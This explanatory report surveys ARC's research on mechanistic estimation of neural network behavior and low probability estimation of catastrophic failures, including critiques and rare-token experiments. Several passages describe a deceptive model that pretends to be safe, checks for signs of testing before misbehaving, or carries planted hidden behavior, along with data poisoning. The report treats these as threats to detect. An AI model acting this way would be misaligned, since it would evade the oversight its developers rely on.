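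The method can also be used for training. Its estimates change smoothly with the weights, so the weights can be adjusted step by step to reduce the estimated loss. The researchers trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. To estimate the average squared difference between the two outputs, they treated the pair as a single network whose two halves receive the same input. They compared this with ordinary training that estimated the loss from 36 random inputs at each step and used about the same amount of computation.

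The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stopped being random as soon as it began to learn. Another is that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel.

### Half-spaces and other random products

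Before it turned to random perceptrons, ARC worked on a simpler problem. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, what is the chance that a random vector x is within 90 degrees of all of them? The vectors within 90 degrees of any one direction fill half the space, so this chance is the fraction of the space where k random halves overlap. It is also the chance that all k neurons of a random one-layer ReLU network are active.

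If the halves were independent, the chance would be 2^−k. For two directions 60 degrees apart, however, it is 1/3 instead of 1/4. ARC's method multiplies the conditions together one at a time, and after each step it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of limited degree. If we allow only straight lines, the best approximation to the first condition is 1/2 + 0.399z, where z is the part of x along the first direction, scaled to variance 1. Multiplying by the second condition and averaging gives

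1/4 + 0.159 · cos 60° ≈ 0.330

which is already within about 1% of the truth. A higher degree gives a closer estimate but takes longer. ARC uses the largest degree d for which n^d is at most 1/ε². Fitting the polynomials in the obvious way would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials reduces this to about k/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, whereas sampling takes kn/ε².

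ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the idea to any problem of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x)

where F is simple and the cᵢ are random. One example is counting the true-or-false settings that satisfy k random clauses such as "A or not B or C". Each clause holds for 7/8 of the settings, so independence predicts a share of (7/8)^k, and the method has to find the correction for a particular set of clauses.

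After each multiplication, the method has to simplify the running product, so it keeps only the features likely to have the largest effect on the answer. That effect depends on how the product will interact with the remaining factors. We can calculate which features to keep without looking at those factors, because we know the distribution they come from. This works when the problem is symmetric enough for the calculation to be fast.

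ARC reports that its methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and random clauses. They do worse than sampling on the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s. In 2025, ARC listed the permanent for tables of 1s and −1s among its solved problems, but it later noted that matching sampling in that case is trivial. ARC released the details as internal notes ahead of a possible paper.

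### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's method for perceptrons breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC is "very confident" that it can be improved. To find improvements, ARC set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron. Only the estimates for the last layer count toward the score. The warm-up round, which opened on May 28, 2026, used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and allowed about 34 billion operations per network.

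A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and may use language models as much as they like. ARC strongly expects the best method to be mechanistic, so the contest could give evidence against ARC's approach.

Phase 1 opened on June 18 with networks 32 layers deep, a budget of 272 billion operations and $50,000 in prizes. Phase 2 ran from August 1 to September 19 and offered $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the algorithm that did most to advance ARC's research. AIcrowd planned to run each team's final program on new networks and announce the results on October 1, 2026.

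*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry in detail. The entry's squared error was about 2.7 times lower than the reference figure for ordinary sampling. Because it also used only 64% of its budget, its score was 4.2 times better. These results are for the 50 public networks, and the contestant cautions that they do not settle the final ranking.

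The entry runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs and averages each network's outputs, instead of tracking cumulants. The directions of these inputs are spaced so that any polynomial of degree five or less has the same average over them as over all directions. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, but this spacing still gave an estimate about 1.5 times better than the contestant's earlier randomized method. Faster matrix multiplication improved the score by another factor of about 1.5 without changing the accuracy.

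By ARC's standard, the change to fixed inputs is not the "mechanistic step" the contestant calls it, because the program still assumes that the tested inputs represent all the others, and it chooses them without using the weights. The contestant also tried to summarize the distribution of signals and pass the summary through the layers, as cumulant propagation does, but every version lost too much accuracy or needed too much computation. One person's failed attempts, made largely with code that language models wrote, don't show that such a method is impossible. Still, this entry's success at 32 layers came from running the network, and ARC has not published a mechanistic method that beats sampling at that depth.

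### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so a method that works at the start might keep working if someone could update it after each training step. ARC expects those updates to be much harder than the base case.

Low-order cumulants may not matter most in a trained network. Suppose 20 neurons each output 1 or −1. The first 19 behave like independent coin flips, and the last is the product of the other 19. Any 19 of the 20 then behave like independent coin flips, so a method that tracked cumulants only up to the fourth order would miss the relation and estimate the average product of all 20 outputs as 0, when the product is always 1. A random wide network is very unlikely to contain such a relation, but training could produce one if it reduced the loss. *Competing with sampling*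 notes that in networks with two layers of weights, if the second layer's weights can be anything, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones, and ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work.

Some trained networks may stay closer to the random case. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and others, who passed means and covariances from layer to layer to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. That result suggests that bell-curve approximations can remain accurate after some training, at least in small networks.

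Random weights can also be hard to handle in a recurrent network. The network reuses them at every step, so interesting structure can arise by chance far more easily than in a perceptron. ARC has no method for random recurrent networks and thinks that finding one might be a large step toward the general principle.

The results so far also do not use the advice. In every random case that ARC has solved, θ is empty, so there is no learned structure for advice to describe, and the estimator works from the random weights or clauses alone. Success on random networks is therefore not evidence for the principle's claim that, for a trained network, advice no longer than a constant multiple of the weights can capture whatever training has built into them.

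## Whether explanations can be found for trained networks

A mechanistic estimator for a trained network needs advice that describes what training has built into the weights. ARC's plan for finding this advice relies on two claims. The existence claim is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. The findability claim is that finding the explanation takes little more computation than finding the regularity did. If only the existence claim is true, the advice for a language model exists but might take a billion times as long to find as the model took to train.

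### The record of mathematics and physics

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano supports the existence claim with a thought experiment. Suppose we write a simple program that searches for solutions to random logic puzzles, and we predict its success rate by analyzing how the search behaves. The analysis might give 1% when the program succeeds 99% of the time. But in essentially every case like this, he says, people have eventually understood the process well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. He thinks most working mathematicians and physicists believe something similar, and that the existence claim is very likely true.

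Machine learning is the exception so far. If Christiano gave randomly generated math problems to GPT-5.6, a 2026 language model from OpenAI, it would solve a high share of them, but nobody can calculate that share from the model's weights. He believes that such a model is more complicated than the systems scientists have already explained, but not different in kind.

David Matolcsi, a theorist who left ARC in January 2025 and became one of its most detailed critics, offers a possible counterexample from mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for this and couldn't find one.

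The presumption of independence predicts the opposite. In a random table with 100 rows and 100 columns, two given rows agree in exactly half their places with probability 0.0796. There are 4,950 pairs of rows, so if we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is

2^10,000 × 0.0796^4,950 ≈ 2^(−8,070)

Mathematicians' methods for building Hadamard matrices explain why the matrices exist at many sizes, but no known argument covers every multiple of four, as the Hadamard conjecture requires. Matolcsi points out that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

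No single example like this can refute the existence claim, because someone might still find an explanation later. ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits is more useful because it could turn out to be false. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* concludes that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits might be common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

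### The cost of explaining

Christiano is much less confident that explanations can be found. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Developers now find far more complex patterns by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. ARC hopes that gradient descent could also find the explanations. This depends on how fast the effort of explaining patterns grows compared with the effort of finding them, and Christiano puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

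History offers some support for his caution. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 but had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957, and they still disagree about how the kind discovered in 1986 works. If it took that long to explain a model after training it, the explanation would be useless because the model would already be obsolete.

Christiano also gives a theoretical argument in an earlier ARC essay, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He starts from the hope that an explanation is no longer than the network it explains. Suppose we find a network by trying all 2^30 settings of 30 bits of weights. If its explanation also fits in 30 bits, we can try every possible explanation in about as many attempts. If we instead improve the network by small random changes, the argument requires that, at each step, updating the explanation never takes a larger change than updating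 the network did. Christiano thinks an argument for this kind of search could probably be extended to gradient descent.

However, an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, the grid simulation mentioned earlier, the rules take about 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between distant cells might be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells that travels across the grid. We couldn't find such a pattern by searching only among descriptions as short as the rules. But the pattern matters only if it often arises by chance from a random starting grid, so we should also come across it if we spend as much computing time looking for patterns as the simulation spends on random cells. ARC therefore conjectured that the compute needed to find an explanation is limited by the compute needed to find and run the model. At the time, it had neither a strong argument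 for this in the worst case nor a clear counterexample.

The search argument assumes that we can score a proposed explanation with little compute. ARC presented this as progress because it would turn part of the vague problem of making AI systems safe into a well-defined search. But ARC still has no general way to score explanations, and without a score, gradient descent has no objective to optimize. ARC's more recent proposal also allows advice that nobody can check.

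A commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the project a bet on P = NP, the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists reject that claim. Christiano replied that the two are unrelated. If P = NP, we could quickly find any short, checkable explanation of a network from the finished network alone. ARC's plan lets the explaining program follow the search that produced the network, which could make an explanation much easier to find.

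### Learning the explanation during training

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this plan "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into a set of weights. The seed fixes the network's starting weights and which training examples it receives at each step. An explaining algorithm A gets the same seed and produces the advice:

θ = T(s), π = A(s), time(A) ≤ constant × time(T)

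Since A has the seed, it can follow all of training and build the explanation as T builds the network. Its time limit is a constant multiple of the training time. If the multiple is 1, explaining the network can double the total computation. ARC considers this small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe, though a company might disagree if its competitors did not do the same.

The mechanistic estimator then has to match sampling on average over both the random context c and the seed s. This requirement is weaker than it might seem, because an average over seeds allows large errors in rare training runs. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, the error in that run can be 100 times the typical limit and the estimator can still meet the requirement. A company might train only a few of its largest models, and the run that produces a deceptive one could be the exception. Meeting the requirement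 would be more reassuring if the explaining algorithm could also recognize an exceptional run.

ARC accepts advice that the estimator cannot check partly because of this accuracy on average, and partly because checking would take too long, as it would for a network chosen for its luck.

Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights and 20 input bits, and each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function that outputs 0 or 1. Most of these functions output 1 on almost exactly half of the million or so possible inputs. Of the 2^1,000 functions, the one that outputs 1 most often does so on about 51.8% of inputs. If we estimate this percentage by sampling more than about 760 inputs, our estimate will usually be closer to the truth than a guess of 50%.

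Now suppose someone has picked the luckiest function, but the estimator doesn't accept this without checking. It has to assume that the untried inputs are split evenly, so it needs to try a large share of the million inputs before its estimate is much better than 50%. In general, ARC calculates that requiring checkable advice multiplies the time an estimator needs by about the number of bits in the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, that factor is at least a trillion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

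Regulators who received the weights and the advice would therefore have to observe the training themselves or trust somebody who did.

### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

ARC's furthest theoretical work on trained weights concerns a very simple network. It has n₀ inputs, which are independent draws from a bell curve, and one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons. The first layer of weights is random. Only the second layer, a list of n₁ numbers v, comes from training. Before a final activation function, the network computes

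f(x) = Σ v_j · φ(w_j · x)

where w_j is the list of random weights for hidden neuron j and φ is its activation function. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, v is the trained part θ and the random weights are the context c.

ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, so it approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and collects the coefficients into tables, one for each degree. The table for degree 1 has n₀ numbers, the table for degree 2 has n₀², and so on. If each w_j has length 1, the entry of the degree-2 table for inputs a and b is

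a₂ · Σ v_j · w_j[a] · w_j[b]

where a₂ is a fixed number that depends on φ. Each entry adds up small contributions from every hidden neuron, so the tables record whatever training has made the neurons do together.

The advice consists of these tables. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the first three tables have 100, 10,000 and a million entries, so together they are about as long as v. ARC says that advice of this length can hold every table the estimator needs, as long as the estimator is competing with fewer than n₁ samples. It also believes that the explaining algorithm can learn the tables while gradient descent trains v. This seems plausible because the entries are simple sums over v, so each change in v changes them predictably.

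The estimator must still use the tables to estimate the network's average output. The mean and variance of f are easy to calculate. The variance is the sum over all degrees d of d! times the sum of the squared entries in table d. Higher cumulants require an infinite sum over ways of linking several tables together. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough to approximate this sum. For a layer that is merely large, ARC needs a way to identify and skip the links that contribute almost nothing. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on this, and warned that the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice. It does not appear to have published a complete solution since.

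Even a complete solution would leave out much of what makes trained networks hard to explain. The hidden neurons in this network respond to the same random combinations of the inputs before and after training, and gradient descent only sets how much weight each neuron gets. In a language model, gradient descent also changes what the neurons respond to, in many layers at once.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no general format for advice about such networks. Its best guess, in *A Mike's-Eye View*, is that advice should resemble a compressed description. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a short program can describe it completely. But that program has to repeat the entire training, which takes far longer than the estimator is allowed. ARC therefore imagines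 a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. It admits that these ideas are half-baked and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that further failure would be a "huge red flag".

### Structure that somebody has hidden

Cryptography gives a reason to think that some networks can't be explained from their weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that we can scramble any program without changing its outputs, making its code almost useless to study. Afterward, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could tell which of two equally long programs with identical outputs the code came from. A network is a program, so this would apply to its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that, in the worst case, standard mechanistic analysis of a scrambled network would be hopeless.

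ARC proposes following the model through training, while its structure is forming and before anything has hidden it, and adding whatever the model learns to the advice. For example, a model might discover that a compound makes refrigerators more efficient but destroys the ozone layer. An estimator without that fact could not predict the harm in the model's plan to use the compound. ARC thinks that extracting every such fact from the finished weights would be completely infeasible, but that an explaining algorithm could probably collect the facts as the model learned them. One ARC researcher loosely accepts a comparison between this approach and training a second model that is honest by design.

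The known methods of scrambling are deliberate, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce anything similar. The objection is therefore strongest when someone has something to hide, as a developer would after planting a secret behavior in a model. Observing the training would help only if the observers could be sure they had seen all of it, including any later changes to the weights.

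Matolcsi has raised a more ordinary version of this difficulty. By the time ARC has a working method, AI companies may be building new products by further training an old base model, and it would be too late to watch that base model's training. He believed ARC saw this as possibly fatal to the plan and might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

### Facts with no compact reason

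Matolcsi's main objection is that some of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, a model tends to predict "Obama" after the word "Barack". A man with that name became famous because of events in American history, and the model has stored only the result, so an explanation of the model has to include the fact without explaining it.

But once we accept some facts this way, it is hard to say where to stop. For example, a model may behave well whenever a tester asks it to. If we accepted that as another brute fact about the training data, we would not learn whether the model was only pretending.

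The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explaining algorithm rewarded for shorter explanations might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and run out of time before it reached the parts of the model where deception might be. Matolcsi considered the problem of how to divide the algorithm's effort crucial and saw no plan for solving it.

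Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC once expected to accept some computational facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about data from outside. How often a chess program loses after giving up its queen follows from computation, so an explanation should account for it. ARC could accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack", because that is a fact about what people have written.

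He would also prefer the simplest facts from which the model's performance follows. "Obama follows Barack" is very short, but "This particular model always behaves well" is about as long as the model itself, because stating it requires describing the model. The explaining algorithm should therefore reject the second fact in favor of many smaller facts about the data and an account of what the model does with them.

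This answers the worry about deception well, at least in theory. A short fact such as "helpful assistants give honest answers" may be true of the training text, but whether the model gives honest answers, and why, depends on its computation. This approach only partly answers the worry about effort because, as Christiano concedes, ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He suggests learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since that should include anything the model could have learned from the data. ARC has not tested the idea, and doesn't plan to until it can explain networks that work in purely computational settings.

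### Data without a formula

No formula describes a chatbot's inputs, so ARC has to learn their distribution from sampled examples. Its rules forbid sampling for the model, which it would still analyze only mechanistically. ARC's researchers justify the exception by arguing that gradient descent has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized nature in that way.

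In the simplest case, suppose the input is a single number from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. The network outputs 1 when the number is above 2 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 2.3%. We have 10,000 examples. If we run the network on all of them and average its outputs, our estimate is typically off by 0.15 percentage points. If we instead use the examples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate how much of the bell curve lies above 2, our estimate is typically off by about 0.05 points.

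The improvement comes entirely from knowing that the data follow a bell curve. If they instead followed a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the true average output would be 3.0%. The calculation would still give about 2.3% however many examples we had, but running the network on the examples would give the right answer.

For text or images, the assumptions would have to be far more flexible. One option is to train a generative model, which turns random noise into realistic examples. The generative model and the network under study can then be treated as one computation with random inputs. Any estimate would then apply to the generative model's imitation of the data, and an explanation would have to cover the generative model too.

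The argument that nature isn't trying to fool anyone also has exceptions. ARC mentions data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the training data. AI systems also now read a lot of text written by other AI systems, and agents read the results of their own earlier actions. Optimization shaped all of these, so ARC's reason for distrusting a model's behavior on samples would apply to them too.

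Many systems also rely on outside tools. If a model does well on a set of tasks because it can run code or search the web, an explanation of its success has to include something about why those tools work. Christiano proposes learning such facts from examples, like other facts about the data. Summarizing the behavior of the people a model works with is much harder than stating that a calculator is reliable.

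ARC has spent little time on any of this. One ARC staff member came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the research in AI safety could avoid real-world data, but he expected the problem to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation for purely computational cases.

### From 432 weights to trillions

The AlgZoo network that ARC has tried and failed to explain fully has 432 weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 2.3 billion times larger. If the work of explaining a network grew in proportion to its size, the larger model would take 2.3 billion times as much work, which might be feasible for a company that could train it. If the work grew with the square of the size, it would take 2.3 billion times that amount. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He doesn't expect to save effort on larger models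 by leaving out fine detail.

A language model also learns to do many things at once. Most of its training consists of predicting the next piece of text, and developers adapt it to particular tasks later. Matolcsi found it daunting that an explanation built during the first stage would have to be general enough to answer questions that arise only in the second. Christiano answers that ARC wants a single explanation, roughly as long as the weights, that works for typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question itself, and the estimator would get finer details by running longer. ARC has not yet shown this for any trained network.

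Christiano gives a 10% chance that ARC will find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot, all before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He puts the findability claim alone below 50%.

Matolcsi puts the chance of the full plan working at essentially zero. But if ARC found one method that could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, he would be extremely surprised and would start to hope that it could extend to realistic models. Explaining networks for only one such task would impress him less. Christiano thinks that if the project is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months of his return in 2026.

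## Estimating the probability of rare failures

ARC most wants to estimate, without sampling, how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its researchers call this low probability estimation. Given a model, an input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, they want to estimate how often the output has the property, even when the property is too rare to show up in a sample.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

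The Alignment Research Center's scheme uses the catastrophe detector from the first section, here called C. The average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from a distribution D is the probability that a model M causes a catastrophe on an input from D. Developers adjust M to lower this probability while a red team, whose job is to make the model fail, adjusts D to raise it.

The scheme extends adversarial training, the common practice where testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers then train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training can't start until testers find a failure. In ARC's scheme, testers could instead write a program that turns random numbers into prompts. The program might never produce a failing prompt, but if developers could estimate its chance of producing one, they could still train the model to lower that chance.

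*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must not happen even once, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be bad but not catastrophic.

One objection is that developers with a good detector could run it on every output during deployment and block the catastrophic ones. ARC replies that the detector may be far slower than the model, and that in an emergency there may be no safe alternative when the detector blocks an action. These replies don't apply to every system. A company that can run the detector on every output and safely refuse requests would get much of the benefit without estimating the probability of failure.

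ARC argues that even a rough estimate could expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model almost never takes one by accident. A deceptive model sometimes takes one deliberately, and it will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If the benign model's probability of catastrophe is 10^−30 and the deceptive model's is 10^−12, an estimate off by a factor of a thousand still distinguishes them, though no feasible amount of sampling would.

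This argument fails if harmless outputs trigger the detector by mistake more often than the deceptive model slips up. It also fails if the model knows of harmful actions that the detector has no chance of recognizing. (A later section asks what a detector can recognize.)

### The cost of a missed correlation

Suppose we analyze the detector and find that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

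10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

In this example from ARC, sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one such case. We can instead estimate its probability by measuring the three conditions separately, with about three million runs, and multiplying the results.

But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, and the estimate is too low by twelve orders of magnitude. We would probably notice this mistake, because about three of the three million runs would meet all three conditions. A weaker relation would be harder to notice. If one input in a billion contains something that triggers all three conditions, the true probability is about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate, but three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

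Presuming independence could easily underestimate the probability of failure in a model that waits for a safe moment to misbehave. Suppose the model runs ten checks for signs of a test and misbehaves when all ten pass, and each check passes on one input in a hundred. If the checks were independent, all ten would pass with probability 10^−20. But all ten pass whenever the model has a real opportunity to misbehave, so if one input in a hundred million is such an opportunity, the true probability is at least 10^−8. Adding more checks of this kind would lower the estimate further, but the model would still misbehave on those inputs.

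Training makes such errors more likely because it rewards any change to M that lowers the estimate, whether the change removes the cause of a failure or hides the relation that makes the failure likely. ARC's example avoids the problem by assuming that we understand the model and the inputs well enough to know that the conditions are independent.

### Beyond the tested inputs

The first section showed that if no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing. If k is a million, a million tests without a failure give no useful bound on the failure rate in use, because they only bound the rate in testing at about three per million, and a million times that is more than 1. But if the failure rate on the test distribution D is 10^−12, the failure rate in use is at most 10^−6.

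A system that makes a billion decisions a day would still fail about a thousand times a day at a failure rate of 10^−6. For it to fail only once a year after the same shift, its failure rate on D would have to be about 3 × 10^−18.

A red team can keep k down to a million by drawing one in a million of D's inputs from a collection of emergencies, such as wars and power failures, and the rest from ordinary use. Even if an emergency made every input come from that collection, no input would be more than a million times as likely as it was in D.

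The bound depends on the true failure rate, so any error in the estimate carries over to the bound. In the example with three conditions, we would conclude from an estimate of 10^−18 that the failure rate after such a shift is at most 10^−12. But if the conditions always occur together, the shift could make the model fail every time.

The bound doesn't cover inputs that D excludes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore suggests a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input in deployment at least a tiny probability. One option is to choose each token (a word or fragment of a word) uniformly at random. But the language models in the paper have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so any given string of 20 tokens would have a probability of about 10^−94. If that string became common in deployment, k would be far too large for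 the bound to be useful. ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs, or having other AI systems rewrite them into more realistic inputs meant to trigger a failure.

No red team could construct some inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. ARC says that D would have to allow distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, so that developers could train out this behavior without knowing the factors. The red team would still have to think of RSA-2048. A model might instead misbehave only after an event that it alone has predicted. ARC hopes that the estimate can somehow incorporate the model's knowledge of its future inputs, but has no method for this.

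### Following a probability through the network

The tail risk essay suggests treating the model and the detector as one long network that outputs 1 or 0, and passing an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. If the descriptions are normal distributions, this is the simplest version of cumulant propagation, the one that tracks only means and covariances.

A more flexible description treats each layer's activations as a sum of many features that switch on independently. Interpretability researchers usually learn such features from samples, but samples would rarely include the features that matter in a catastrophe. ARC found a way to calculate one layer's features from the previous layer's, so that even events too rare to sample have some effect on the result. However, the calculation still mostly favors features that describe typical behavior accurately. A feature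 for "lethality" might matter greatly for the probability of a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing an ordinary input. ARC left open how to give such features enough weight.

One of two deeper flaws ARC sees in the layer-by-layer approach is that it discards information about how the network computed each quantity. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But h is too complicated for the method's description to capture, so the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 1/2. Avoiding this error requires noticing that the two layers do the same calculation, which means describing all the layers together.

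The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. A network might check its own activations for consistency and output 1 if the check fails. The check never fails on a real input, but a description that gives impossible combinations some probability would predict failures. Allowing only combinations that some input produces is too strict, because the estimate then becomes the exact failure rate on some set of inputs. Suppose we can't tell whether a function outputs 0 on all N inputs or outputs 1 on exactly one of them, and each is equally likely. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). Under the strict rule, the estimate can be above zero only if the function outputs 1 on some input, and we can't tell whether it does. ARC concluded that a good estimate might not correspond to any probability distribution over activations.

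No method can be accurate for every network, because estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least as hard as solving the hardest logic puzzles. For example, a model might misbehave only if its input solves a puzzle with 1,000 clauses, each true for 7/8 of possible inputs. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated probability of (7/8)^1000, or about 10^−58. If someone wrote the clauses at random, this estimate is correct on average over such puzzles, although any particular puzzle may have no solution. If training selected a puzzle that is easy to solve, the estimate could be far too low. ARC hopes that any information training used to select the puzzle is also available to the estimator, which is the findability claim from the previous section.

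ARC thought researchers were more likely to fail at finding good estimation methods than at specifying a catastrophe whose probability was worth estimating. When it published the essay, the methods it had tested had not outperformed one based on searching for failures. Cumulant propagation has since estimated the probability of rare events well in random networks, but the best evidence on trained language models comes from experiments that ARC published soon after the essay.

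### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, and Python code ending in a colon, with each token chosen independently. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but limited each method to about 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually miss the target.

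Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common, then reweights them to correct for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when two particular words both appear in the prompt, and each word independently appears in one prompt in 10,000. Under ordinary sampling, the pair appears about once in 100 million prompts. If we instead sample prompts in which each word appears half the time, a quarter of them contain both words. Such prompts are 25 million times as common as under ordinary sampling, so we count each one as 1/25,000,000 of a success. The estimate is 1/4 × 1/25,000,000 = 10^−8, the true probability.

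For a real model, the methods have to find which prompts to favor. Token-gradient sampling calculates how much each token in each position tends to raise the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. Random-walk sampling changes a prompt one token at a time and tends to move toward prompts that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

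The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates how often the target would score highest.

The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, applies the presumption of independence. It takes the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target output and one containing everything else. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, then treat them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target. Sorting the parts makes it possible to count these without checking every pair.

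This recombination helps most when both parts contribute equally to the rare event. In that case, finding an event with a probability of one in a billion takes roughly 30,000 runs instead of a billion. If the event depends on only one part, recombining gives no advantage.

The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared logarithmic errors into the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

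| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell-shaped curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Token-gradient sampling | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Random-walk sampling | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and its advantage over extrapolation was largest in the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton suspect that random-walk sampling does better on larger models because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. However, quadratic logit decomposition beat random-walk sampling on Spanish words at all three model sizes. With a larger computational budget, quadratic logit decomposition improved only up to a point and remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its weakness is the assumption of independence.

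*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not try them because it was more interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower the resulting estimate is essentially adversarial training. Importance sampling also fails when such inputs are too hard to find. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the chance of that output by treating the hash as random. An overview of ARC's work describes the goal as selecting models for which we can't explain, "even hypothetically", why they would ever behave catastrophically.

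The test was also much easier than the real problem. Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and a simple filter could block a single forbidden token. The failures that worry ARC would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that their definition can cover more complex failures, such as "writes buggy code", if another language model judges the output, but they did not test this.

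### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

The figures in the table come from corrected estimates. The importance sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's main measure of error infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They compared the uncorrected estimates on the same models and inputs, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and added a method of their own.

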